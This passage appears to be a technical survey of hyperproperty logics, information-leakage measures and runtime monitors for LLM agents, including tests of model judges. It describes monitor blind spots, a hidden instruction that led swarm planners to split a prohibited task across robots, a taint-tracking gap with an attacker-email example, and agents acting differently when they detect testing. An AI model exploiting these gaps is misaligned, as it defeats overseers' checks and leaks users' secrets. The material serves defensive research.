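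A method that takes less computation treats the check as a game. One player reveals the given runs step by step while the other builds the matching run. If the second player has a winning strategy, the system satisfies the rule. If not, the system may still satisfy it, because the second player can't see what the first will reveal later. Suppose the agent settles on a lease length early when the plan contains cuts, but at the last moment when it doesn't. To match a run without cuts with one that has them, the second player would have to guess the length before the first reveals it. Researchers can fix this with *prophecy variables*, which give the second player some information about the rest of the given runs.

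Testing whether rules contradict each other also becomes harder. If any system satisfies a formula with only universal quantifiers, then so does a system with just one of its runs. As Finkbeiner points out, one can therefore ignore the trace variables and test an ordinary LTL formula. If an ∃ follows a ∀, no algorithm can decide for every formula whether some system satisfies it.

HyperSTL extends the same ideas to numerical signals. Its atoms can compare readings from several runs, as in |total_π − total_π′| ≤ 500, which limits how far the agent's spending may differ between two runs. *Task and motion planning of dynamic systems using hyperproperties* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses HyperSTL to plan robot movements. In one case, an observer watching the robot must not be able to tell four steps ahead that it will enter a secret area. The planner found a suitable path and a second path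 that passes through the same position four steps before the first enters the area, but completes the same task without entering it.

Zhao and colleagues also timed their search for 50-step plans. It took 0.5 seconds for formulas of the form ∃∃, 5 seconds for ∃∀, 7 seconds for ∃∀∃ and 60 seconds for ∃∀∃∀. When there are infinitely many possible control inputs, the search might never finish, so they limit the number of rounds and may miss a plan that exists.

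### Monitoring stored runs

A monitor for an agent usually receives runs one after another. For a rule with k universal quantifiers, the basic method stores every run so far and builds an automaton that recognizes violations by k runs. It tracks a separate automaton state for each combination of k runs that includes the current one. With 1,000 stored runs, a new run belongs to 2,001 ordered pairs or about three million ordered triples. If the order of the runs doesn't matter and no run can conflict with itself, checking 1,000 pairs is enough. The tool RVHyper checks for such shortcuts.

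This method compares two runs only up to the end of the shorter one. If the agent crashes in one run before replying, the pair shows no violation, even if the secret caused the crash.

A more serious difficulty is that useful pairs of runs may never occur. The firm has one staffing plan at a time, and the landlord may ask only once. The 2025 paper *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* addresses this with *generators*, functions that accompany the specification and produce the missing runs. Generators make sound monitoring possible for some rules that mix ∀ and ∃. One such rule is opacity, which requires every run with a secret to look the same to an observer as some run without it. For an agent, a natural generator would repeat the request with a different secret.

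Corresponding events can also occur at different steps in two runs. Suppose a web page shows the landlord the agent's latest reply, and the agent looks up market rents in only one of the runs.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lookup | no reply | no reply | one year |
| Without the lookup | no reply | one year | one year |

Under HyperLTL, the two runs differ at position 2. But if the landlord can't measure the delay, only the sequence "no reply, one year" matters, which is the same in both runs.

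Logics for *asynchronous* hyperproperties allow for this. The logic in *Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems* (2025) adds quantifiers over versions of a run in which some steps repeat, so that a formula can specify versions that line up. In *Hypernode Automata* (2023), runs move at their own speeds within a phase and synchronize before the next one. That would suit an agent whose phases are the turns of a conversation. Chalupa and Henzinger presented the first monitor for asynchronous rules in *Monitoring Hyperproperties With Prefix Transducers* (2023). It matches stretches of different lengths from different runs. The field has not settled on one logic. *The Complexity of Asynchronous HyperLTL* (2026) lists four and notes that the complexity of many basic verification problems is still open.

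### A rule that every single run satisfies

*Local Allow, Global Deny*, by Pandey and colleagues, examines what the need to compare runs means for the checks that developers attach to agents. Its example is an assistant that may tell others when its user is free or busy, but not why. The same slots are free in two runs. In one, a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other, that busy slot holds a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is acceptable on its own, but the choice between them depends on the confidential reason.

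Their rule has two parts that the policy must supply. D is the view of the secret context that the task may use, which here is the free/busy status of each slot. α is the part of the output that matters, such as the slots offered, any reason given and the recipient. For a run t, let low(t) be its public inputs, hi(t) its secret context and obs(t) what it discloses. A set of runs satisfies the rule if, for all t and t′ in the set,

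low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) together imply α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

The main theorem is that a monitor that reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violation of this rule. The proof is short:

1. Take any run t and imagine a system in which t is the only possible run. The only comparison is between t and itself, so the system satisfies the rule.
2. A monitor that flags t would therefore raise a false alarm on that system.
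3. A monitor without false alarms can't flag any run, so it detects nothing in systems that leak either.

The proof holds however the monitor decides, so a more capable model doesn't help. It also holds for any D and α. If no two runs could break the rule, for example because α ignores the whole output, there is nothing to detect. Otherwise the rule is a 2-safety hyperproperty that no trace property can replace.

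The theorem counts an alarm as false if *any* conceivable compliant system could have produced the run. A firm that knows how its agent normally behaves may be able to do better, if it accepts some errors. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives the exact limit. Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of single runs from a clean system and a leaking one. A monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the clean runs it approves and the leaking runs it blocks. For any one-run monitor, this is at most

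½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to any set of runs. If an agent discloses another customer's address and it looks like any other address, TV is 0 and no monitor can beat 50 per cent. If the agent gives "O+" as a delivery address, TV is 1 and a simple check catches the leak. An offer of slot 11 tells a monitor little unless it knows which slot the agent would otherwise have chosen.

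Model judges can also miss violations that are visible in a single run. In Xu's tests at TV = 1, a 20-line program scored 100 per cent, while nine language models averaged 60.9. Adding one sentence instructing the models to check whether the value was of the right kind raised the average of seven of them from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent.

### What judges detect with one run and with two

Pandey and colleagues gave nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, ten versions of the calendar example three times each. Each of the 30 cases had two runs of three steps each.

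| What the judges saw | Result |
|---|---|
| Leaking pair, one step at a time | eight judges blocked none of the 30 cases; Kimi-K2.6 blocked 3 |
| Harmless pair, one step at a time | seven blocked none; DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked 2 and Kimi-K2.6 blocked 1 |
| Obvious violation, one step at a time | all nine blocked all 30 |
| Leaking pair, both runs together | eight flagged all 30; Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17 |

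Kimi-K2.6 blocked three leaking cases and one harmless case, and DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked two harmless ones. With numbers this small, Kimi-K2.6's blocks of leaking cases probably reflect general caution, since it judged each step without seeing the second run. The last row shows only detections, and Pandey and colleagues don't report how often the judges flag two harmless runs shown together. A judge that flagged every pair would also score 30 out of 30.

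Xu's experiments do measure false alarms, though with older models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. When the models saw a single run, their average balanced accuracy was 50.5 per cent. It was 50.4 per cent when they were asked to imagine a second run and compare it with the first. The imagined value matched the real one only 1.2 per cent of the time, because the models mostly repeated the value they had just seen. A real second run raised accuracy to 65.8 per cent, and an explicit rule for comparing the runs raised it to 90.0 per cent.

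Pandey and colleagues also compared six existing defences, without running them, by what their published designs can observe. The two strongest, Fides and SAFEFLOW, cover seven of eight classes of violation, but none of the six compares runs, so all of them miss the calendar leak. The researchers built the calendar assistant in LangGraph, a common agent framework, and a guard that checked each action allowed every step of both runs.

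In the live test described earlier, an agent broke a consent policy in 22 of 60 runs. The policy set a cumulative limit on disclosure, which a monitor can enforce by watching a single run. A guard that checked each action against the user's purpose still allowed violations in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that tracked the total allowed none, and it blocked none of 120 harmless runs. A second agent, based on Gemma-4, never broke the limit, so its runs did not expose the weakness of the per-action check.

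A solver found the leaking pair by self-composition, searching for two permitted runs with equal public inputs, equal free/busy views and different offers. Pandey and colleagues kept the formal models small enough to check the solver by listing every possible run, and the agents' tasks were synthetic. These limits don't affect the theorem, but they leave open how often agents leak this way in real work.

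### Agents that choose at random

If a language model picks between slots 10 and 11 at random, two runs can differ by chance. A judge that flags every difference would wrongly flag an agent that leaks nothing. The appropriate rule is probabilistic noninterference, which requires that the confidential reason not change the *probability* of any offer, given the public inputs and the free/busy view.

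No monitor can decide from one run whether an agent leaks, because any run it observes could have come from a safe agent or a leaking one. Pandey and colleagues prove that more runs give statistical evidence but never certainty. Suppose a safe agent offers slot 10 half the time, whether an ordinary meeting or an interview follows, and a leaking agent offers it 50 per cent of the time before an ordinary meeting and 51 per cent before an interview. Either agent could produce any finite record of offers.

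Xu shows that the number of runs needed to detect a difference of ε grows as 1/ε². Under the usual statistical conventions (5 per cent false alarms and an 80 per cent chance of detection), an auditor needs about 390 runs of each kind to distinguish 50 per cent from 60 per cent. Distinguishing 50 from 51 per cent takes about 39,000 of each.

Li and colleagues define a version of the rule with a tolerance. For every context and every pair of secrets, the distributions of everything the agent sends out may differ by at most δ. Testing a few contexts gives little evidence about the others, and an attacker may be able to choose the context.

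In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 over 80 scheduling episodes in which only the hidden reason varied, and found no leak. They conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the leak rate is at most 3.7 per cent per episode. However, such a leak is a difference between two sets of episodes, and by their own theorem no single episode contains one. The audit rules out a large effect on the offers, but 80 episodes could easily miss a shift of a few percentage points.

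Their first analysis had reported a leak because its program counted wording that happened to differ, although the slots on offer were the same in both conditions. Their choice of α ignores such differences. But if the wording varies with the reason, a recipient who notices the pattern can still learn from it. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the raw output, which includes every such difference.

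### Ways round the theorem

A monitor of one run can catch these leaks if the firm accepts false alarms. *Taint tracking* attaches a label such as "secret" to data and passes the label on to anything computed from it. A gatekeeper then blocks labelled data from leaving. This works well when a program copies a secret into a message, but information can also escape through a choice between actions, as in this version of a classic example:

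```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(attacker, "rich!")
```

Garby and colleagues use an example of this kind to show a gap in CaMeL, which labels a variable only on the branch the program takes. If the balance is above the threshold, `tmp` becomes false and is labelled secret. The program then skips the fourth line, so `rich` stays true and unlabelled, and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. Either way, the attacker learns which side of the threshold the balance is on.

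In the calendar example, the assistant sends only free slots, which it may disclose, so a tracker that follows copied data finds nothing to block. A tracker that also follows decisions would have to label everything the model writes after reading the reasons. It would catch the leak but also block nearly every honest offer.

LLMbda, Garby and colleagues' language for writing agents, gives each conversation with a model a label that covers every message in it. A program can limit the spread of labels by asking a question in a temporary copy of the conversation, or by clearing the conversation. The interpreter they verified is the one that calls the model, so their proof of noninterference applies to the agent that actually runs. But the free/busy view comes from a secret calendar, so a program has to reclassify it explicitly before sharing it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the person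 who wrote that step chose the right view.

Paired tests don't need labels, but someone has to decide which differences count. Xu tested two rules on replies that could leak information in the requested field or in a passing remark. Models that compared only the requested field caught 99.7 per cent of leaks there, with 0.9 per cent false alarms, but only 1.4 per cent of leaks in the remark. Models told to flag any difference caught 90.4 per cent of leaks in the remark, but also flagged 75.7 per cent of clean cases. The second run must use simulated tools, or the agent may pay an invoice twice. An agent may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested.

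The firm can prevent the leak without comparing runs by keeping the secret out of the computation. In *secure multi-execution*, which Devriese and Piessens introduced in 2010, a system runs one copy of a program for each level of secrecy. The copy that produces public output receives dummy values in place of secrets. For the calendar, a separate program would first reduce the entries to "free" and "busy", and the copy of the assistant that writes to outsiders would receive only this reduced calendar. Its offers then can't depend on the reasons someone is busy, even if it chooses at random.

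Pandey and colleagues point out that the separation requires an extra execution and prevents the assistant from putting the hidden information to good use. For example, it could no longer avoid offering a slot straight after a difficult interview. The separation must also extend to the assistant's memory. If the copy that writes to outsiders can read notes from an earlier session in which the assistant saw the full calendar, its offers can depend on the reasons again.

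## Measuring how much many outputs leak together

A useful agent has to reveal something, and a declassification rule doesn't limit how much its permitted answers reveal together, as with the supplier who asks about every day of the director's year. Researchers in *quantitative information flow* measure that total. They call it *leakage*, the amount by which outputs improve an observer's knowledge of a secret. (Differential privacy, another way of budgeting disclosure, limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of an output.)

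### Channels, guesses and bits

The theory treats the agent as a *channel*, a table C with a row for each possible secret x and a column for each possible output y. The entry C(x, y) is the probability of output y when the secret is x. The observer starts with a *prior*, which gives each secret a probability π(x), and updates it after seeing the output.

- *Prior vulnerability* is the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try before seeing anything: V = maxₓ π(x).
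- *Posterior vulnerability* is the average chance after seeing the output: V′ = Σᵧ maxₓ π(x) C(x, y).
- *Min-entropy leakage* is log₂(V′/V), so each bit doubles the chance of a correct guess.
- *Shannon leakage* is H(X) − H(X | Y). Here H(X) = Σₓ π(x) log₂(1/π(x)) is the observer's initial uncertainty, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after the output.

Suppose the office agent guards a random four-digit PIN and tells callers whether a guess is right. Before any guess is checked, a caller has a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming the PIN. The first guess is right 1 time in 10,000, and the caller then knows the PIN. Otherwise 9,999 PINs remain, and the caller's next guess has a 1 in 9,999 chance of being right. Averaged over these two outcomes, the caller's chance of naming the PIN after one check is 2 in 10,000. This is double the original chance, so the min-entropy leakage is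 1 bit. The Shannon leakage is only about 0.0015 bits, because the answer is almost always "wrong" and rules out a single PIN.

After k different guesses, either one of them was right or none was, which gives k + 1 possible outcomes. The caller's chance rises to (k + 1) in 10,000, and the min-entropy leakage is log₂(k + 1).

| Checked guesses | Chance of then naming the PIN | Min-entropy leakage | Shannon leakage |
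|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 bit | 0.0015 bits |
| 99 | 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 4,999 | 1 in 2 | 12.3 bits | 7.1 bits |
| 9,999 | certain | 13.3 bits | 13.3 bits |

The chance of guessing a secret after a leak depends on both the number of bits leaked and how hard the secret was to guess beforehand. Ten bits of min-entropy leakage raise the chance of a correct guess to about 10 per cent for the PIN, but only to about one in a billion for a random 40-bit code.

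### What each measure is right for

Min-entropy leakage suits secrets such as PINs, where one correct guess does the damage. Shannon leakage is roughly how many fewer yes-or-no questions an observer needs, on average, to work out the secret after seeing the output. It suits secrets that are valuable piece by piece, such as a customer list.

Shannon leakage can hide a serious risk when the secret is a password. Suppose two agents each hold a random 40-bit access code. Agent A reveals the whole code if its last three bits are all 0, and otherwise reveals only that they aren't. Agent B always reveals the first six bits. Shannon leakage rates A as slightly safer, at about 5.2 bits compared with 6 for B, even though A reveals the whole code in one case out of eight and someone who has seen B's output has a 1 in 17 billion chance of guessing the code. Min-entropy leakage is 37 bits for A and 6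 for B. Smith (2011) surveys the theory that researchers built on min-entropy because of weaknesses like this one.

Min-entropy leakage can miss information too. Suppose the landlord thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of staff cuts, and the agent offers a one-year lease in 60 per cent of runs with cuts and 10 per cent of runs without them. A one-year offer should raise the landlord's estimate of the chance of cuts to 40 per cent. "No cuts" is still the best guess whatever the agent offers, so the min-entropy leakage is zero, although the Shannon leakage is about 0.09 bits. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2011) prove in *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* that, for deterministic programs, zero leakage under either measure is equivalent to noninterference if every secret has some chance of occurring. The lease example shows that this equivalence does not hold for min-entropy leakage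 when an agent chooses at random.

A more general measure replaces the single guess with a *gain function* g(w, x), the observer's gain from action w when the secret is x. Vulnerability is then the highest expected gain. If predicting cuts correctly is worth three times as much to the landlord as predicting no cuts correctly, hearing "one year" changes the landlord's best action, and the leakage is positive. *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) gives axioms for measures of this kind. For any gain function, seeing an output never lowers the expected gain on average, and processing the output further never raises it.

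### Why a cap on each reply does not cap the total

The firm keeps secret the highest price it will pay for a contract, which is a whole number of thousands of euros from 1 to 1,024. A supplier may ask whether the firm would pay a given price, and the agent answers yes or no. Each answer leaks at most one bit, but the supplier can halve the range with every question, so ten answers reveal all ten bits of the secret. Similarly, Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library, could leak at most about 64 kilobytes per request, but attackers could send more requests.

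The *capacity* of a channel is its highest leakage over all priors. For a deterministic system, the capacity under both measures is log₂ of the largest number of different outputs possible for any one choice of public inputs. If each reply has a capacity of at most b bits, whatever the agent has already sent, then n replies together have a capacity of at most nb bits. For example, ten yes-or-no answers can form only 1,024 different sequences, even if the supplier chooses each question after hearing the last answer.

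Choosing each question based on earlier answers shortens an attack without raising the maximum it can reveal. Boreale and Pampaloni prove this in *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* for systems that keep no memory between queries. A supplier who had to submit all the questions in advance would need 1,023 instead of ten to be sure of finding the price limit. Boreale and Pampaloni also prove that a fixed list never has to be longer than the length of the adaptive attack multiplied by the number of available questions.

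With unlimited queries, the maximum leakage depends only on which secrets produce the same answers to every available question, so the firm can cap the total by limiting which questions the agent answers. If the agent answers questions about only seven evenly spaced prices, the supplier can place the limit in one of eight bands, which reveals at most three bits however long the supplier keeps asking. Adding fresh random noise to each answer doesn't give the same protection. If each answer is correct with probability two-thirds, a supplier who asks the same question 101 times and takes the majority answer will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The agent can prevent this by storing its first answer to each question and repeating it.

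Overlapping replies leak less than the sum of their capacities. If the agent has said that the director is free all day on Friday, the answer to a question about Friday morning adds nothing. PIN checks overlap heavily because at most one can return "right". Each check has a capacity of one bit, but 99 checks have only 100 possible sequences of answers, so together they leak 6.6 bits instead of 99.

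Replies can also leak more together than separately. Suppose the agent puts a random bit in one email and says in another whether that bit equals a secret bit. Either email alone reveals nothing about the secret, but the two together reveal it. The firm therefore has to measure what each reply leaks when combined with everything the agent has already sent.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, convert a limit on each reply into a minimum number of queries. Suppose there are K equally likely secrets and each reply leaks at most I bits by Shannon's measure. To identify the secret with an error probability of at most ε, an observer needs at least

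((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

queries. For the PIN and an error of at most 10 per cent, this gives 11 queries at one bit per reply, and 110 at a tenth of a bit.

If the observer can adapt, I has to be the capacity of a reply rather than its leakage at the start. A PIN check leaks 0.0015 bits when 10,000 PINs are possible, but a full bit when only two remain. The lower bound is therefore 11 checks, although a caller needs 8,999 to have a 90 per cent chance of identifying the PIN. Kaneko and Baldwin also state a simpler bound, log₂(1/ε)/I, which can't hold in general. If the secret is a single bit and one reply reveals it, one query is enough, but the formula gives a minimum of ten for an error probability of 1 in 1,024.

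### Leakage bounds as hyperproperties

A deterministic system's capacity is above q bits exactly when the system has ⌊2^q⌋ + 1 runs with the same public inputs and outputs that all differ, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Yasuoka and Terauchi prove that "capacity at most q bits" is a k-safety property when k is this number of runs, and not for any smaller k. When q is 0, the rule is noninterference and k is 2. When q is 10, k is 1,025, so self-composition would need 1,025 copies of the system and would compare 524,800 pairs of outputs. Yasuoka and Terauchi doubt that the method is practical.

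Testing can find some violations with much less work. *NIFuzz* (Blackwell, Becker and Clark, 2025) describes a tool that generates inputs automatically and counts the different outputs it sees for the same public input. It detected all the known leaks in 14 programs, the largest with 278,000 lines of code. If such a tool finds 1,025 outputs, the capacity is above ten bits, but finding fewer doesn't prove that the capacity is ten bits or less. The count measures leakage only if the program is deterministic, because random choices also produce different outputs.

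Limits on leakage for a particular prior behave differently. The table assumes a deterministic system, equally likely inputs and a fixed q.

| Rule | Class |
|---|---|
| Capacity at most q | k-safety, with k = ⌊2^q⌋ + 1 |
| Min-entropy leakage at most q, no public inputs | k-safety, with the same k |
| Min-entropy leakage at most q, public inputs allowed | not k-safety for any k |
| Shannon leakage at most q, with or without public inputs | not k-safety for any k |

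The last two rules fail because further runs can lower an average. Suppose a system has four possible secrets and gives a different output for each, so its Shannon leakage is 2 bits. If the system also accepts 1,020 other secrets and gives the first output for all of them, the leakage falls to about 0.03 bits. The four original runs are still possible, so observing them isn't enough to prove that the leakage is above one bit. Min-entropy leakage stays at 2 bits because there are still four outputs, but adding public inputs that reveal nothing can lower it in a similar way.

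Yasuoka and Terauchi (2012), in *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties*, show that a limit on Shannon leakage is hyperliveness, so no finite set of runs can refute it. This assumes that the set of possible secrets can grow. For a four-digit PIN it can't, and 10,000 runs would always be enough to show a violation, though that is little practical help. They also find that if q is an input to the rule instead of a fixed number, a capacity limit is still hypersafety but, like the rule about passwords with any number of parts, is not k-safety for any k.

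A limit can also be much stricter than it sounds. Clarkson and Schneider considered the rule that a program leaks less than a given number of bits over every series of experiments, where leakage is measured by how far each output corrects the observer's beliefs. They classed this rule as hypersafety. Yasuoka and Terauchi show that if the rule covers all possible beliefs, a deterministic program satisfies it only by leaking nothing, because an observer who thought the true secret almost impossible can gain any number of bits from one output. The firm therefore has to decide which prior beliefs its limit covers.

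### Leakage along one actual run

Averages over all possible outputs help the firm decide whether to deploy an agent, but a monitor that must decide whether to let a conversation continue needs a measure of how much that conversation has revealed. The obvious measure, the observer's uncertainty before the actual output minus the uncertainty after it, can be negative, as Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025) show in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*. With their numbers, suppose the landlord gives "no cuts" a probability of 7/8, and "cuts in sales" and "cuts in IT" 1/16 each. The agent then reveals that there will be cuts. The landlord's uncertainty rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit, because the two remaining plans are equally likely. The measured leakage is −0.33 bits, although the landlord has learned the most important fact about the plan.

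Soares and colleagues instead judge the old and new beliefs by the same standard, the probabilities after the output. The old beliefs gave each remaining plan a probability of 1/16, which costs log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The new beliefs give each 1/2, which costs 1 bit. The leakage is the difference, 3 bits. If p(x) is the probability of secret x after the output, the formula is

Σₓ p(x) log₂(p(x)/π(x)).

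This is never negative, and its average over all outputs is the ordinary Shannon leakage. The same approach works with other gain functions.

A filter that reduces leakage on average can still increase it in a single run. Suppose the true answer to a sensitive question is "no", and a privacy filter that flips a third of all answers happens to change it to "yes". A second filter, which reduces average leakage by changing half of all "yes" answers to "no", happens to change it back. An observer would guess wrong from the first filter's output but right from the final output.

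Tracking leakage during a run also gives little warning of a large leak. After 99 wrong guesses at the PIN, the leakage along the run is only 0.014 bits, but a correct guess then raises it to 13.3 bits. Suppose a gatekeeper blocks any reply that would take the leakage over a budget of ten bits. It blocks only the reply "right", so the caller learns the PIN from the refusal. To avoid this, the gatekeeper has to consider every reply the agent might give and refuse the question if any of them would exceed the budget. With a ten-bit budget, it would have to refuse even the first guess.

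The firm could instead count each reply as log₂ m bits, where m is the number of possible replies, and have the gatekeeper end the conversation before the total exceeds a limit. The total depends only on the trace, so staying within the limit is a safety property, like the daily spending limit. The limit also bounds the capacity of the whole conversation, provided that the list of possible replies doesn't depend on the secret and the observer sees nothing else, such as delays. Refusals count as replies, so ten answers chosen from "yes", "no" and "I can't say" add up to 15.8 bits. The method ignores overlap in what the replies reveal, so it would count 99 PIN checks as 99 bits. It is also too strict for free text, because an email of 100 characters from an alphabet of 64 counts as 600 bits regardless of its content.

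## Many agent instances acting at once

At the end of the month, the firm starts ten copies of the office agent. Each copy, or *instance*, pays suppliers 18,000 euros in one day, which is within its daily ceiling of 20,000 euros. Together, the ten instances spend 180,000 euros.

If the firm wants one ceiling of 20,000 euros for all ten instances, it can treat them as a single larger system. The *joint trace* of that system contains the events of every instance, and the shared ceiling is G(total ≤ 20,000), where the total is their combined spending. This is a trace property, not a hyperproperty, because the ten instances act in the same run rather than in alternative runs. The hyperproperty "any ten possible runs of one instance spend at most 20,000 euros in total" would forbid any run that spends more than 2,000 euros, because the same run can be chosen ten times.

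A monitor that reads only one instance's trace can't detect a breach of the shared ceiling, and attackers can exploit this. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) describes a simulated surveillance mission in which language models planned the actions of four robots. A hidden instruction led the planners to split a prohibited collection task among the robots. No robot's own monitor detected a violation, but a monitor that combined their evidence did.

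However, the firm may be unable to observe the joint trace, because the instances run on different machines, their clocks disagree slightly, and their reports take time to arrive.

### Causal order and vector clocks

Lamport showed in 1978, in *Time, clocks, and the ordering of events in a distributed system*, that "happened before" is only a partial order in such a system. Babaoğlu and Marzullo (1993), in *Consistent Global States of Distributed Systems*, define it as *causal precedence*. Event e precedes event f if

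- both belong to the same instance and e comes first,
- e sends a message and f receives it, or
- a chain of such steps leads from e to f.

Two events are *concurrent* if neither precedes the other. Some real order existed, but the messages don't reveal it.

A *vector clock* records the causal order of events. Each instance keeps a list with one counter per instance, adds one to its own counter at every event, and attaches the list to every message it sends. The receiver sets each counter in its list to the larger of its current value and the value in the message, then adds one to its own counter. Event e causally precedes event f exactly when the two lists differ and no counter in e's list is larger than the matching counter in f's.

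Suppose instances A and B each start with an allowance of 10,000 euros, and A transfers half of its allowance to B.

| Event | Vector clock (A, B) |
|---|---|
| a1. A reads an invoice | (1, 0) |
| a2. A sends B 5,000 euros of allowance | (2, 0) |
| b1. B reads mail | (0, 1) |
| b2. B receives the 5,000 euros | (2, 2) |
| b3. B pays a supplier | (2, 3) |

Events a1 and b1 are concurrent, while a1 precedes b3.

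If a monitor asks both instances for their allowances, A may answer after a1 and B after b2. The monitor then adds 10,000 and 15,000 and gets 25,000 euros, although the firm issued only 20,000 and the instances never held these two amounts at the same time. A *consistent global state* includes, for every event it contains, all the events that precede it. The monitor's state is inconsistent because it contains b2 without a2. The error is visible in the vector clocks, since b2's clock counts two events of A and the monitor has included only one. Babaoğlu and Marzullo give a similar example in which a monitor reports a "ghost deadlock", where three processes seem to be waiting for each other but never were.

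### Possibly violated, definitely violated

Even with vector clocks, many orders of events may fit the same observations. Cooper and Marzullo (1991), in *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates*, therefore proposed two questions a monitor can still answer. A condition *possibly* held if at least one order that fits the observations passes through a global state where the condition is true, and it *definitely* held if every order that fits them does.

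Suppose A and B each pay 15,000 euros and later get a full refund, and the firm allows at most 20,000 euros to be outstanding at any time. The table gives the amount outstanding in each global state.

| | B has not paid | B has paid | B has its refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A has not paid** | 0 | 15,000 | 0 |
| **A has paid** | 15,000 | **30,000** | 15,000 |
| **A has its refund** | 0 | 15,000 | 0 |

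A run starts at the top left and moves one step right or down at a time until it reaches the bottom right. If A and B exchange no messages, the run may have gone through the centre or round the edge, so a violation is possible but not definite. If instead each instance tells the other when it has paid, and requests its refund only after receiving the other's message, the top-right and bottom-left states become inconsistent. Every remaining run goes through the centre, so the violation is definite.

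Without refunds, the total paid can only rise, and every possible order of payments ends at the same total. So if a ceiling was possibly exceeded, meaning in at least one order, it was definitely exceeded, meaning in every order. Cooper and Marzullo state that no condition can be detected as definite if the processes never communicate, but a rising total is an exception.

They also describe a way to detect that a condition is true right now. Any process about to make the condition false must be blocked until the monitor has caught up, which changes the behaviour of the system being observed.

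### The number of global states

An instance with 20 events has 21 local states, including the one before its first event. Ten such instances that exchange no messages have 21¹⁰ global states, or about 1.7 × 10¹³, and all of them are consistent. A monitor that checked a million states a second would need more than six months to check them all. *Fast and Work-Optimal Parallel Algorithms for Predicate Detection* (2020) gives a general bound of mⁿ global states for n processes with m local states each. *Techniques and Applications of Computation Slicing* reports that finding a consistent state that satisfies a given condition is NP-complete even for conditions of a simple form, so no efficient method is likely to work for all such conditions.

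Many useful conditions can be checked without examining every combined state. To determine whether one instance could have been editing the supplier list while another was paying, a monitor only has to find two concurrent local states, one where the first instance is editing and one where the second is paying. To find the highest total that could have been outstanding at once across ten instances that exchange no messages, it can add up each instance's highest outstanding amount. With 21 local states per instance, the monitor reads 210 numbers instead of checking 21¹⁰ combined states.

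Closely synchronized clocks also remove most of the uncertainty about the order of events. *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues, 2024) treats events on different machines as ordered if their timestamps are at least ε apart, where ε is the most that any two clocks can differ. If no two of the 200 events in the example are closer than ε, only one order is possible, and it has 201 global states. *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* (Stoller, 2000) reports that standard protocols keep clocks within a few milliseconds of each other on a local network and usually within a few tens of milliseconds across the internet. With clocks this close, only events that happen almost simultaneously remain unordered.

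Stoller also says that vector clocks are hard to add to software whose source code is unavailable, and that they miss *hidden channels*, through which processes influence each other without sending messages. For example, if instance A changes a supplier's bank details in a shared database and instance B then reads them, A has influenced B, but a vector clock that is sent only with messages between instances doesn't record that influence.

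When some events remain unordered, Bonakdarpour and colleagues give each rule one of three verdicts. A rule is satisfied if every order the clocks allow satisfies it, violated if every such order violates it, and unknown otherwise. Their exact method uses a constraint solver and can be very slow. A faster method covers a larger set of orders, including some impossible ones. Its definite verdicts are still correct, and it was up to a million times faster in their experiments, but it returns "unknown" more often. They combine the two methods to avoid losing precision.

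### Deciding on what one agent knows

An agent that has to act now can't wait for someone to reconstruct the joint trace. It can use only the events in its own causal past. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, provides a logic for such decisions. Causal Past Logic has the operators "previously" and "since", which follow one agent's own events, and two ways to refer to another agent:

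- @A(φ) means that φ is true at A's latest visible event.
- @A.x is the value of the variable x at that event.

An event is visible if it causally precedes the current event or is the current event.

In Bollig's main example, a TestRunner agent tests a patch to a program, a Security agent scans it, and a Committer agent decides whether to merge it. Part of the condition for merging is

@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed).

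This requires a visible pass with no visible failure or new round of tests after it. A similar formula covers the security scan, and two more conditions ensure that both reviews apply to the version the Committer is about to merge.

The TestRunner reports a pass, but a later test fails. The message about the failure is still in transit when the Committer decides whether to merge. The latest result it can see is the pass, so the condition is true and the Committer merges a patch that has already failed a test. A monitor with a single log of all events, sorted by send time, would have blocked the merge, but the Committer doesn't have that log.

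The formula correctly describes what the Committer knows, which is weaker than "no test has failed". Developers could remove the difference by making the Committer wait for a message that all tests on this version have finished, but every merge would then take longer.

To evaluate these formulas, each agent attaches to every message its vector clock and a table with the truth value of each part of the formula at the latest event it knows of from each agent. The receiver copies the rows for which the sender has newer information. Bollig proved in the proof assistant Lean that this method always gives the result the definition requires. Checking the merge condition took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test with a fixed formula, the added data grew from 1.1 kilobytes with two agents to 17 kilobytes with 32.

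Bollig also asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, to write two workflows from short descriptions, three times each. All six final versions gave the expected results. In one attempt, Codex first put "since" outside the @ operator, so it referred to the wrong agent's history, and then found the mistake with its own tests.

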